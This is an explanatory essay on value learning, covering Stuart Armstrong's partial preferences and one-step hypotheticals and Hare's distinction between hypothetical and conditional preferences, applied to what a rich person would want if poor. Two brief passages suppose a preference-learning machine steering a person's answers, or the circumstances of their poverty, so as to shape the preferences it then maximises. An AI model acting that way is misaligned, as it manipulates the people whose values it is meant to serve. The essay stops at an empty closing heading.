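# Which of a person's preferences to trust about a situation they have never been in

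## Partial preferences and how a value-learning method finds them

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research on how a machine could work out what a person wants from evidence about them, so that programmers don't have to write the goal down in full. Much of this work deals with familiar matters, such as how to drive a car or which of two answers reads better. Preferences about situations the person has never been in are harder to learn. A comfortable person asked about life in poverty, or anyone asked about a world of uploaded minds (people copied into computers), will usually have an answer, but it may not match what they would think once there. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed this mismatch in a short March 2019 post, *Models of preferences in distant situations*. The post distinguishes what a person would judge once in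 a situation, what they now think about it, and what they want only because they have the facts wrong.

The post is one of many small pieces behind a larger research agenda. In that agenda, Armstrong proposed a way to turn one person's preferences into a single utility function, which gives every possible world a number, higher for better worlds. The agenda starts from a negative result about behaviour.

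### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function behind somebody's behaviour. This can be more useful than copying the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, thought a reward function often describes behaviour far more concisely. A reward function can also guide a self-driving car on roads where there is no human driving to copy. Developers of today's language models use human feedback in a related way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this feedback as an indirect metric for the reward the developers actually want.

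A value-learning method needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Someone who loses at chess, for example, usually did not want to lose. Researchers commonly assume that people choose well apart from random noise, but human errors are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked whether a learner could drop the assumption and infer a person's goals and errors together.

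Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly for every state, so further observation can't help. Even so, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because any $R$ can be paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but they also use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts in this state of ignorance, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result.

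Normally one escapes from a result like this by favouring simple hypotheses. Here that fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and exhibit three silly pairs:

- a planner that always puts out $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere (the person wants nothing);
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else (the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do);
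- a planner that takes the action with the lowest reward, with the negative of that same reward function (the person is perfectly anti-rational).

Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so it cannot be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The silly pairs add only a few lines to $\pi$, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Flipping the sign of both halves of any sensible pair also gives the same behaviour at nearly the same complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

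The results hold for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations like flipping a sign are short to write, and one can construct a language in which they fail. That the sensible pair is *more* complex than the silly ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. They argue that a sensible account has to include a great many numbers about human bias, enough to explain even why an irrelevant figure seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign-flip result does not depend on the conjecture and is a serious problem by itself. Similar tricks might also split the history of the universe into silly laws and silly initial conditions, so one could object that the argument proves too much. But a physicist with a silly split still gets the observations right, whereas a machine that maximises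 the reward half of a silly split can do a great deal of damage.

The more natural objection is that people constantly infer each other's wants and are often right. Armstrong replies in *Is my result wrong* that humans have "empathy modules" that estimate what other humans want, and that they predict behaviour from those estimates. These modules supply the missing assumption about how behaviour relates to wants. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that a machine without them could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong's result and adds that inference can be very brittle when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly off. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that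 a system trained on behaviour may mistake human irrationalities for values and then optimise for them.

### Preferences inside mental models

A poker example in an appendix to the 2018 paper suggests a solution. Alice holds two kings, and with the shared cards she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and calling fits both. The way she decides shows which one she has. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below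 one half, she wants Bob.

Armstrong also bases his agenda on locating preferences in the models that people run in their heads. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that people misstate their preferences in court, in politics and in ordinary company. When they know they are lying, their words differ from what they are modelling, and he takes the model as the preference.

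Armstrong calls this a *normative assumption*, his and Mindermann's term for a premise about goals or rationality that no observation can establish. Even a complete map of a person's brain would not establish whether the outcome the brain marks as "better" is what the person wants. Armstrong chooses to assume that it is. This gets around the 2018 theorem because the theorem concerns only behaviour, and mental models are further facts about a person. One drawback is that two people who would act alike in every circumstance can now have different preferences. Another is that somebody has to say which brain activity stands for "Bob" and which for "money". This is the old symbol grounding problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their reading of Alice works only if the labels in her procedure mean what they seem to mean. Assigning these meanings is probably the least secure part of the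 method, and Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that identifying the models is also the most important part.

The models are small. Someone on the way to the cinema would like a friend to come along, and the model in which they want this contains the film, themselves, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost nothing else in the universe matters to it. Armstrong calls a preference of this sort a *partial preference*, and in March 2019 he gave it a formal definition in *Partial preferences and models*. Split the description of a world into foreground variables $y$, which the person is thinking about, and background variables $z$, which they are not. Write $y + z$ for the complete world that the two make together. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the judgement that

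$$y^+ + z \ \text{ is better than } \ y^- + z \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $Z$ is the set of backgrounds that the person tacitly allows for.

His example is deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might include present tiredness, future health, and how people will look at a running adult, or it might include only a monster coming up behind. The background includes the GDP of Sweden, the distance of the Voyager 2 probe from Earth, and the number of deaths from malaria. The person can be badly wrong about these without it affecting the choice, but only within a reasonable range. If Voyager 2 were about to land on the person, its position would matter to the choice. So $Z$ contains a set of mostly unspoken expectations about the world, and the preference is conditional on those expectations being true.

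In *Toy model piece #1* (July 2019), Armstrong replaced this definition because it cannot express "the more people smile, the better". It compares exactly two foreground values, so it can rank two smiling people above one but cannot put one, two and three in a single ranking. He replaced it with a *preorder*, a ranking that may leave many worlds uncompared. In a preorder, every world is at least as good as itself, and if $c$ is at least as good as $b$ and $b$ is at least as good as $a$, then $c$ is at least as good as $a$. The preorder for smiling ranks two worlds by how many people smile in each, provided that everything else about the worlds is the same.

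Preorders turned out to be too permissive, and in September *Toy model piece #4* replaced them with a one-to-one map that pairs each world with a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one fewer person. According to the same post, the split into foreground and background works locally but may not work globally, which matters for unfamiliar situations. For example, "one more person" makes sense in an idyllic village, an Earthbound humanity or a civilisation spread across the stars, but "this village, with a trillion inhabitants" does not describe anything.

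### One-step hypotheticals

A person uses at most one such model at a time. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about their taste in music or their views on inheritance tax, though they could state either at once if a friend asked. To find these unused preferences, Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* considers short interventions, such as a question, an email or something on a television in the background. Each would lead the person to use a model and make a judgement within it, even if only silently. Formally, Armstrong takes every short intervention that could come *first* in a given period, perhaps a week, and maps each one to the models and judgements it would prompt. Only one intervention can actually come first, so nobody could try them all on a real person, and the machine has to estimate the responses.

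Armstrong wants something close to an unvarnished first reaction, so the questions are short and come first. A long conversation changes the person having it, and a machine that both asks the questions and later acts on the answers could use that conversation to produce the preferences that suit it.

A *one-step hypothetical*, in the stricter sense, is a question about a situation that is new to the person, who is otherwise left unchanged. An example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up tomorrow. Armstrong describes asking such questions as the very first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, though his version does not make anyone smarter. When a reader of the post asked whether these questions reveal a hidden preference or force the person to invent one,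 Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, more than answers to everyday questions do, and he treats the pattern of contradictions as information.

Partial preferences are harder to apply in distant situations, because the background conditions leave their normal range. The distance is moral rather than physical, and Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* remarks that ancient China is further from us than *Star Wars* is. One of his toy examples, in *Toy model piece #3*, has a default world with art and 45 smiling people, and a preference for more smiles that applies only where there is art and between 40 and 50 people smile. The preference therefore doesn't apply to a world with no art and 4,000 smiles. Human concepts have a similar problem when features that normally occur together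 no longer do. Opposition to slavery rests partly on the fact that slaves do not want to be slaves. That would not be true of a species bred to enjoy servitude, though the word "slavery" would still apply.

A short question cannot fix this. Someone asked whether they would walk or run home on a lunar base will fill in gravity, air and the neighbours' stares from life on Earth, because the question gives no other details. Giving those details would take a long briefing, and the method rules out long briefings because whoever writes one can steer the answer.

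### From fragments to a utility function

The synthesis elicits partial preferences, generalises them, weights them and adds them up. The machine elicits them by estimating the person's responses to one-step hypotheticals. It then groups similar preferences and generalises them, so that each ranks all possible worlds by its own narrow criterion. For a single preference, *Toy model piece #1* gives three worlds in ascending order scores of −2, 0 and 2, and gives 0 to any world the preference does not mention. A commenter objected that this gives the same average score to a chain of good worlds and a chain of miserable ones. Armstrong answered that the difference has to come from a further preference, one that ranks misery below comfort. That seems right, but it makes the scores for unfamiliar worlds depend heavily on whether the person has a preference that covers them, and a world can score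 0 only because the machine never elicited a preference about it.

Each preference also carries a weight, which reflects how strongly the person holds it, and the original plan was to multiply by the weights and sum. In *Toy model piece #5* Armstrong found that the plain sum misbehaves. Suppose that someone prefers A to B and B to C, both with weight 1. Under his normalisation the sum places A one unit above C. Add the preference for A over C, which the other two already imply, and the gap doubles to 2. His replacement treats each preference as trying to hold its two outcomes apart by a distance equal to its weight, and picks the utility function with the smallest weighted total of squared misfits. If the gap from A to B and the gap from B to C are both $x$, the quantity to minimise is

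$$2(x-1)^2 + (2x-1)^2,$$

which gives $x = 2/3$ and puts A above C by 4/3. That is a compromise between the 2 that the two short comparisons ask for and the 1 that the direct comparison asks for. So "add" in the four steps really means "fit". In October 2019 Armstrong ran the full procedure on a simple artificial agent with contradictory preferences, in *Full toy model for preference learning*.

People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. A smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes is one. In the synthesis, meta-preferences mainly adjust the weights of other preferences, so the smoker's wish lowers the weight of the craving. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the procedure as sorting preferences by level and aggregating them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. A higher-level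 preference does not automatically win. For example, a vague wish to be consistent need not override a strong love for a particular person. Meta-preferences can also change the default rules for combining preferences. By default, preferences about the world are added up, while preferences about one's own identity, which Armstrong considers more fragile, are combined by a rule that keeps any one of them from losing too much.

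Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only their being underdefined is really hard to deal with. His example of an underdefined value involves a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to govern as an autocrat. Voters think they should resist tyranny but wait out a disappointing election result, and this case has features of both. They have no partial preference about it, because they have never considered it.

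That example involves one country and familiar institutions. A powerful AI system could change far more than who governs, and the more it changes the world, the more of its decisions will concern conditions no human has lived in. Armstrong's later work on extending concepts to new circumstances starts from the same worry. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says the outcome will be hideous if a system's model of the world changes while its goals keep their old, naive definitions. Most of such a system's decisions therefore lie outside the range in which people's partial preferences hold. There the elicitation step may return nothing, or several conflicting answers from the same person.

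## Three preferences about one unfamiliar situation

Armstrong's example has three statements about what X, a rich person, would do with money if they were poor. The first is a fact that X may not know, which is that they would put consumption before saving. The other two come from X, who says they would put saving before consumption and also that they would get their personal accountant to recommend the best plan for poor people.

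X's *in-situation judgement* is the one they would make if they really were poor, and it favours consumption. Armstrong lists it among X's partial preferences, which stretches the term, because none of X's current mental models contains it. He points out that X does not have this judgement and may never have it, though he is tempted to treat it as the genuine preference. The judgement could also depend on whether X became poor through medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or one dubious investment. A machine that was going to act on the judgement might influence how X became poor, and so help determine the preferences it would then maximise.

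Armstrong calls X's statement about saving a correct interpretation of X's current "(meta-)preferences" about poverty, but he cautions that these preferences will change if X becomes poor. Acting on them could leave a poor X railing against limits that X chose while rich.

The accountant statement is a *mistaken-model preference*, something a person wants because they have the facts of the situation wrong. X has imagined poverty as their present life with less money, and so assumes they would still have an accountant. Armstrong discounts this preference as factually incorrect and does not discuss it further.

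He expects a good synthesis to reach an acceptable outcome whether it puts the in-situation judgement or the statement about saving first, and he does not choose between them. We can demand this of a synthesis, but it leaves open what we can learn about X from the statement about saving.

### A forecast or a wish

"If I were poor, I would save" can mean two things. It can be a *self-forecast*, X's belief about what they would judge in poverty, or a *present wish*, what X now wants to happen if they are ever poor, whatever they would want by then. Armstrong does not draw this distinction himself, but his wording gives a reason to draw it. He introduces the statement as X's judgement about what their judgement would be, which is a belief, and a few sentences later he treats it as a preference.

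X's forecast is false, because the example stipulates that a poor X would put consumption first. A wish can't be true or false, so X could learn that they would want to spend the money and still hope, without any confusion, that somebody stops them.

Philosophers describe the difference as one of direction of fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare separated telling someone *that* something is so from telling someone *to* do something, and grouped desires and intentions with telling someone to do something. If a statement doesn't match the world, the fault is in the statement, but if an action doesn't match an instruction, any fault is in the action. So when a poor X spends the money, X's forecast was wrong, but X's wish was only unfulfilled.

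It's unclear from the sentence alone which of these X meant, but a short follow-up question can help: "Suppose you turned out to want to spend the money. Would you still want it saved?" If X says yes, they have a wish that doesn't depend on the forecast. The question is a one-step hypothetical, and X can answer it without believing the supposition.

Even if the answer is yes, what X wants is still somewhat ambiguous. X may want the money saved, in which case an automatic deduction from their wages would be enough. Or X may want to be the kind of person who would still value saving when poor, which is a meta-preference that no bank arrangement can satisfy.

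### Hare's vocabulary

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare needed a similar distinction for a different purpose. He argued that a moral judgement requires us to imagine ourselves in the position of everyone our action affects, with their preferences as well as their circumstances. We therefore have to separate the preferences we would have in an imagined case from those we have now about it.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates Hare's argument with a professor who would like to cycle to his department on a fine day. Two students waiting there, John and Mary, would prefer him to drive. If the professor were John, he would want the professor to drive. This is a *hypothetical* preference, which the professor does not actually have. But he may now have a preference about what should happen if he were John. Hare calls this actual preference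 about a hypothetical case a *conditional* preference. He also believed that full knowledge of the hypothetical preference commits a person to a matching conditional one. One can accept the distinction without accepting this principle, which is known as Conditional Reflection.

Hare's other set of terms refers to times. A *now-for-now* preference is one that a person has now about the present. A *then-for-then* preference is one that a person has at another time about that same time, and a *now-for-then* preference is one that a person has now about another time. Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates these terms in *Logic Fact and representation*, his book on Hare, with his own smoking. He wants a cigarette now and knows from experience that he will want another in an hour or so, but he would now prefer to have the willpower to refuse that one. He can hold this now-for-then preference while being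 nearly certain that his then-for-then preference will contradict it. The now-for-then preference therefore can't simply be a forecast of what he will want, because it opposes what he accurately forecasts.

In these terms, X's in-situation judgement is a hypothetical preference, and X's present wish is a conditional one. If X does become poor, the first is a then-for-then preference and the second is a now-for-then preference. The two sets of terms are not quite interchangeable, because the smoker's hour will pass whatever he does, while X may never be poor. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* lists future and hypothetical preferences as separate kinds of non-actual preference. Neither set of terms covers the self-forecast, because it is a belief rather than a preference.

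Armstrong uses "conditional" in another sense. His examples in *Conditional meta-preferences* include wanting to believe a philosophical position if someone produces a very convincing argument for it. A preference like this changes with the evidence. X could similarly want to save if poor, but want to drop the idea if living in poverty showed them that saving was pointless there. Whether X's wish still held after the forecast failed might then depend on why the poor X preferred to spend.

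Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that a wish can still be satisfied after its owner stops having it, because satisfying a desire only requires the desired event to occur. His example is someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later on, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to. Deathbed wishes work in the same way. So the rich X's wish could still be satisfied even if a poor X would rather spend, though whether anyone ought to satisfy it is a separate question.

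Hare at one point favoured the poor X's preference. Under his "requirement of prudence", a person should want, above all, to satisfy their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. X's wish about poverty is now-for-then, so the in-situation judgement would override it. But Hare introduced the requirement as a simplifying assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his belief that a full account "would assign weight to all preferences".

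Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. He suggests one could instead argue that genuine now-for-then preferences are very rare, and that most apparent ones are misleading expressions of some other preference. On that view, X's talk of saving might express only the pleasure X takes today in being a thrifty person. This is plausible for some of what people say about distant situations, but it doesn't fit deathbed wishes, since someone who wants their garden looked after when they are dead is not hoping to enjoy it.

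### Why one error counts and the other does not

Armstrong's verdicts look uneven. X wrongly expects to have an accountant, which is a mistake about the world, and wrongly expects to save, which is a mistake about themselves. Armstrong discards the accountant preference because of its error but keeps the saving preference despite its error, and he does not explain why he treats them differently.

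Separating the forecast from the wish explains most of it. As a forecast, "I would save" deserves no better treatment than the accountant. It is a false belief, and a machine that already knows X would spend has nothing to learn from it about X's judgement in poverty. As a wish, the statement need not contain an error at all, because one can want to save in poverty without believing anything about what one would want there. The accountant statement also has both readings, but the error spoils both. X will not consult an accountant they cannot afford, and would hardly go on wishing to do so once they saw the problem. (What X wants from the accountant is presumably good advice, and a method could keep that part.)

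A wish can still *depend* on an error. *Logic Fact and representation* describes a man who wants to spend his winter holiday in the south of Sweden, solely because he wants to go cross-country skiing. It seldom snows there. He could still go, but he ought to give up the wish when he learns about the snow. X's wish to save could depend on the false forecast in the same way. If X wants to save when poor only because they expect to be glad of it then, and they would not be glad of it, their reason for the wish is gone. If X wants to save so that their children inherit something, the wish doesn't depend on the forecast.

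A preference counts, then, if it would survive correction. An error about oneself or about the world may or may not undermine it. X could misjudge the price of bread in a poor district, for example, and still want to save after learning the real price. Hare applied a test of this sort, which he took from the philosopher Richard Brandt. He gave equal weight to equally strong preferences, provided they survive exposure to logic and the facts. Here, the facts include what X would want in poverty.

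One could also defend Armstrong's asymmetry by arguing that some mistakes are easier to avoid than others. Hare thinks it is irrational to ignore relevant facts that are available, or not to look for those that are easy to get. Anybody can find out that poor people do not have personal accountants. It can be much harder to find out how one would react to something. In one of Hare's examples, a visitor to Egypt accepts a cup of coffee without knowing that it will be Turkish, which they have never had and will dislike. The host could tell them what kind of coffee it is, but, as Rønnow-Rasmussen observes, they have to drink it to know whether they like it. Similarly, someone who has never been poor probably has to experience poverty to know how they would react to it.

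This excuses X for making a bad forecast, but it doesn't give a machine with better information a reason to rely on that forecast. *Logic Fact and representation* proposes that an observer who knows more than the person concerned should consider only the desires that the observer has reason to think would survive if the person made full use of the observer's well-supported beliefs. A machine following this rule would check whether X would still wish to save after learning that a poor X would rather spend, regardless of whether X could have found this out alone.

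The news need not persuade X to give way, either. Ingmar Persson, one of Hare's critics, argues that when a now-for-then and a then-for-then preference conflict, it is probably because the beliefs the person has in mind have changed. He thinks that whether the then-for-then preference should prevail depends on whether this change widens or narrows the person's view. Poverty might do either, since X would learn what it is like to be short of rent but might also become unable to think about anything beyond this month's rent.

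### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

Another of Armstrong's cases challenges these definitions. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, he considers someone who wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow, but who mistakenly expects to want apples again. Their preference may change simply because they are bored after a week of apples.

If tomorrow is the situation, the person's in-situation judgement favours oranges. Their self-forecast is that they will want apples, which is false. They probably have no present wish for apples tomorrow, because hardly anyone, except perhaps someone on an apple diet, wants to eat apples tomorrow regardless of what they will feel like eating. If we didn't separate forecasts from wishes, we would have to treat this person as Armstrong treats X and call "apples tomorrow" a correct interpretation of their current preferences.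 A machine that gave that interpretation priority would bring apples to somebody who wants oranges. If we do separate them, we can reject the forecast as false, and no wish for apples remains for the machine to act on.

The case also shows that the definition of a mistaken-model preference is too loose. Someone who is wrong about their taste in fruit tomorrow is, in a sense, wrong about the facts of tomorrow. If that made "apples tomorrow" a mistaken-model preference, X's statement about saving would be one too, and Armstrong would have to discard both. So "the facts of the situation" must exclude what the person would judge there.

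Armstrong calls the case a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time instead of at a single moment. This is easy with preferences about fruit, because one can ask again tomorrow. It doesn't help with X, who may never be poor, and it would be wrong to make X poor to find out.

He adds that a single moment could be enough in theory, if the person has a meta-preference such as wanting to follow different tastes at different times. This is also a present wish, but it is a wish to defer to the person's judgement in the situation. It settles the fruit case, because no other wish conflicts with it there. X may have the same general wish alongside the specific wish to save when poor, and in poverty the two would conflict. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that much of the real inconsistency in human desires lies in preferences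 of this kind, and had not seen a good model of the wish to follow one's own whims.

### Numbers for the example

Armstrong gives no figures for X, so the ones below are invented to illustrate what happens when a method weighs these preferences against each other. As in Rabinowicz's cycling example, the sign of a number gives the direction of a preference and its size gives the strength. In that example, the professor's preference for cycling is +4 and the students' preferences against it are −3 and −2. For X, positive numbers represent preferences for saving and negative numbers represent preferences for consumption.

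| X's preference | Strength |
|---|---|
| In-situation judgement after medical bankruptcy | −6 |
| In-situation judgement after alcoholism | −5 |
| In-situation judgement after a bad investment | −1 |
| Present wish about poverty | +3 |
| Taste for saving while rich | +6 |

If the three routes into poverty count equally, the average in-situation judgement is

$$\frac{(-6) + (-5) + (-1)}{3} = -4.$$

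The self-forecast has no row because it is a belief, not a preference. X believes that their in-situation judgement would be positive, and that belief is false on all three routes.

The taste for saving while rich is a now-for-now preference about the money X has today. X could enjoy saving when there is plenty to spare and still be only moderately keen on it for a life in which there isn't. The taste is easy to mistake for the present wish, since both favour saving and both belong to the rich X. A machine that inferred X's preferences from their bank statements would mostly measure the taste (+6) and would have little evidence about the wish (+3).

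Comparing the five numbers also assumes that they share a scale. Rabinowicz calls it highly contentious that different people's preferences can be measured on a single scale, and grants this only for the sake of argument. It may help a little that all of X's numbers measure one person's preferences, but the −6 is the strength of a preference in a life X has never led.

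## Whether knowing what you would want commits you to wanting it now

Suppose X accepts the correction. They now know that if they were poor they would want to spend the money, and they know how strongly they would want it. Hare thought that anyone who fully knows this already wants, for that case, to spend. This is Conditional Reflection, which Allan Gibbard named in 1988. As Rabinowicz states it, the present preference must have the same sign and the same strength as the hypothetical one. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, writes it as an inference:

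$$\text{from } \; p > \text{pref}(x) \; \text{ infer } \; \text{pref}(p > x),$$

where ">" stands for "if … then". The first formula describes X: if X were poor, X would prefer to spend. The second is something X wants: that if X is poor, X spends.

Hare's argument is the strongest for deferring to the in-situation judgement, because it doesn't require X to give way to anybody. If Hare is right, a well-informed X already agrees with the judgement X would make if poor, and a value-learning method that could predict in-situation judgements would have little need to study present wishes.

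How much the principle requires depends on whether the new preference replaces X's old one or is added to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Hare to mean that we endorse our hypothetical preferences "other things being equal", which suggests that they are added to whatever else we want. With the invented strengths for X, adding the −6 for a medical bankruptcy to the present wish of +3 gives −3, so X on balance wants the money spent. Adding the −1 for a bad investment gives +2, so X still wants it saved. If the new preference replaces the old one, X wants the money spent in both cases.

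### From suffering to preference

Hare's argument, as Elstein reconstructs it, starts from a very tight connection between suffering, believing that one is suffering, and wanting the suffering to end. Hare then claims that someone who believes they would suffer in a hypothetical situation wants, now, for that suffering to end if they are ever in it. This is plausible, because if a man told us he understood perfectly how much a burn would hurt him but didn't mind whether he got burned, we would doubt that he understood. Finally, Hare extends the claim from suffering to preferences of every kind.

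He also relies on the claim that the word "I" is "not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". Calling a person "I" expresses more concern for satisfying that person's preferences than for satisfying other people's. So when X says "if I were poor" rather than "if somebody were poor", X has already begun to favor the preferences X would have if poor.

Hare wanted to use the principle in moral arguments between people. A motorist who would like to move a bicycle to make room for his car imagines being its owner, who mildly objects to the move. This gives the motorist an equally mild objection to anyone moving the bicycle in the case where he is the owner. But he has to imagine being somebody else altogether, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether "my being Napoleon" is a situation at all. Rabinowicz has a related worry. He takes Conditional Reflection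 to express self-concern, which may not apply if, as the philosopher Zeno Vendler held, imagining being another person means only taking up that person's perspective on the world.

X's case avoids these problems, since a poor X would be the same person with less money. It also avoids what Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The motorist ends up with one preference about the actual situation and another about a hypothetical one. Since these don't conflict, Hare needs a further argument before he can balance them. X's present wish, however, conflicts with the preference X gets by reflection, because both are about poverty. Conditional Reflection is therefore more likely to work for Armstrong's examples than for the ones it was made for.

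The step from suffering to preference is much weaker. Hajdin calls Hare's wording a category mistake because it treats suffering as a kind of preference, when suffering is a kind of preference-*frustration*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that suffering feels like something, whereas many desires are dispositions that we seldom feel. For example, a person still wants a decent pension while asleep. We can fairly say that someone indifferent to a future pain hasn't grasped it, but there may be nothing comparable to grasp about a future desire for a pension, beyond the fact that one will have the desire.

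### Preferences nobody would want to inherit

Rabinowicz's main objection uses the example of a sadist. I can know that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist, without now wanting to cause pain in that situation. If anything, I now hope that somebody would stop me.

Elstein gives two similar examples. Someone may know that they would want heroin if they were addicted to it, or that they would eat a lot of crisps if they believed crisps were healthy, but they needn't now want to get the heroin or eat the crisps in those cases. He concludes that the principle holds only for hypothetical preferences that we do not judge irrational. We normally take on the preferences of the person we call "I" because we care about that person's interests, and preferences are usually a good guide to interests. When we have a positive reason to think a preference is not a good guide, we correct it. Elstein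 insists that this reason must be more than a difference between the hypothetical preference and our own.

His ice-cream example shows how the correction works. Suppose I like chocolate, but I am considering a case in which I prefer strawberry and have mixed up the tubs. I would then reach for the chocolate, thinking it was strawberry, but I should want the strawberry tub for that case. I defer to the taste I would have there and correct only the mistake about the tubs, so my present liking for chocolate is irrelevant. Similarly, if a poor X would want to spend only because they wrongly thought the bank was about to seize their savings, X could now set that preference aside and still take a poor X's other preferences seriously.

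The sadist is a harder case for the principle, because a sadist may have no false beliefs and reason perfectly well. Rabinowicz says that we don't endorse preferences that are corrupted "by my present lights". But if I can decide by my present lights what counts as corruption, the principle gives the in-situation judgement much less authority than it seemed to have. X could dismiss a poor X's interest in spending as a corruption caused by poverty and go on wishing to save. If I can't decide that way, it's unclear what entitles me to reject the sadist's wish. Elstein's rule that a difference is not enough stops X from dismissing the poor X too easily, but X still needs a present standard to say which differences are bad.

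People may not even be able to step back from their preferences in the way this requires. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, traces his ambivalence about Conditional Reflection to this question, and reports that Hare thought people could not get such critical distance from their preferences. That seems wrong about ordinary people, since smokers regularly step back from their desire to smoke.

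### The parallel with beliefs

Hare regarded Conditional Reflection as a conceptual truth, so anyone who lacked the matching preference would lack full knowledge. Rabinowicz suggests that we might instead treat it as a requirement of rationality, a condition on people who are ideally "self-integrated and self-confident". On this weaker reading, X can know what X would want if poor without wanting it now, but is then open to criticism. A machine could therefore infer from X's knowledge at most what X ought to want now.

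A well-known principle about beliefs has the same form. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, as Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains it, tells us to make our present confidence equal to the confidence we expect to have later. If I am certain that tomorrow I will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, I should be 70% confident now. If I think it equally likely that I will be 60% or 70% confident, I should be at

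$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65.$$

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose I am 50% confident of rain now and know that I will be 70% confident tomorrow. Today I will sell you a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if it rains. Tomorrow I will buy it back for 70p, losing 20p whether or not it rains.

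Rabinowicz once suggested that a similar argument might support reflection for preferences. Suppose the rich X pays £10 for a lock that will close their savings account if they become poor. X then becomes poor and pays £10 to have it opened. X has lost £20, and the account is just as it was. However, Rabinowicz notes that van Fraassen's result needs the hypothetical situation to have a positive probability, and the probability that I will occupy exactly another person's position is zero. So nobody can set up a Dutch book against a person who violates Conditional Reflection in Hare's own cases.

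That limit doesn't help X, who does have some chance of becoming poor. But the lost £20 doesn't show which preference X should give up, because X would also keep the money by sticking to the old wish once poor. A predictable loss also doesn't always show that the present attitude is at fault. In Pettigrew's example, someone who has just taken magic mushrooms knows that in ten minutes they will be highly confident that they are floating in outer space. They could lose money by betting on their location now and again in ten minutes, but it would still be absurd for them to start believing now that they are in space.

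Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker principle, that we should defer to our future beliefs when we know that they will be rational and that we will reach them from our present ones by a rational process. The reason is that such beliefs will be at least as well informed as our present ones. It's not obvious how a preference could be better informed. One answer is that some things are objectively more valuable than others and our preferences are estimates of how valuable they are. Pettigrew illustrates this view with Effie, who is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. By 30 she will rate a military career at either 8.2 or 1.8, and she thinks the two equally likely. The average is 5, which is her rating now. Effie needn't choose between her present and future values, because her present values already take account of what she expects to learn.

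Another of Pettigrew's characters, Franklin, belongs to a pension scheme that offers to give a tenth of his pension to health charities, education charities or neither. He prefers health to education, and either to giving nothing. He has watched relatives and acquaintances change their priorities as they aged, and he knows that by retirement he will put education first. He thinks both rankings, and the change from one to the other, are rational. Under the weaker principle, he must put education first now, but Pettigrew observes that we don't usually think he has to.

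Elstein could reply that preferences about charities fall outside the principle. He thinks we take on hypothetical preferences only so far as they concern our own interests. I can understand that I would want Venice to survive if I cared about it, without now wanting it to survive in that case. If Elstein is right, X has a reason to adopt a poor X's preferences about their own food and heating, but Conditional Reflection does not apply to a poor X's views on how the city should spend its taxes.

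### Full knowledge of a life one has not led

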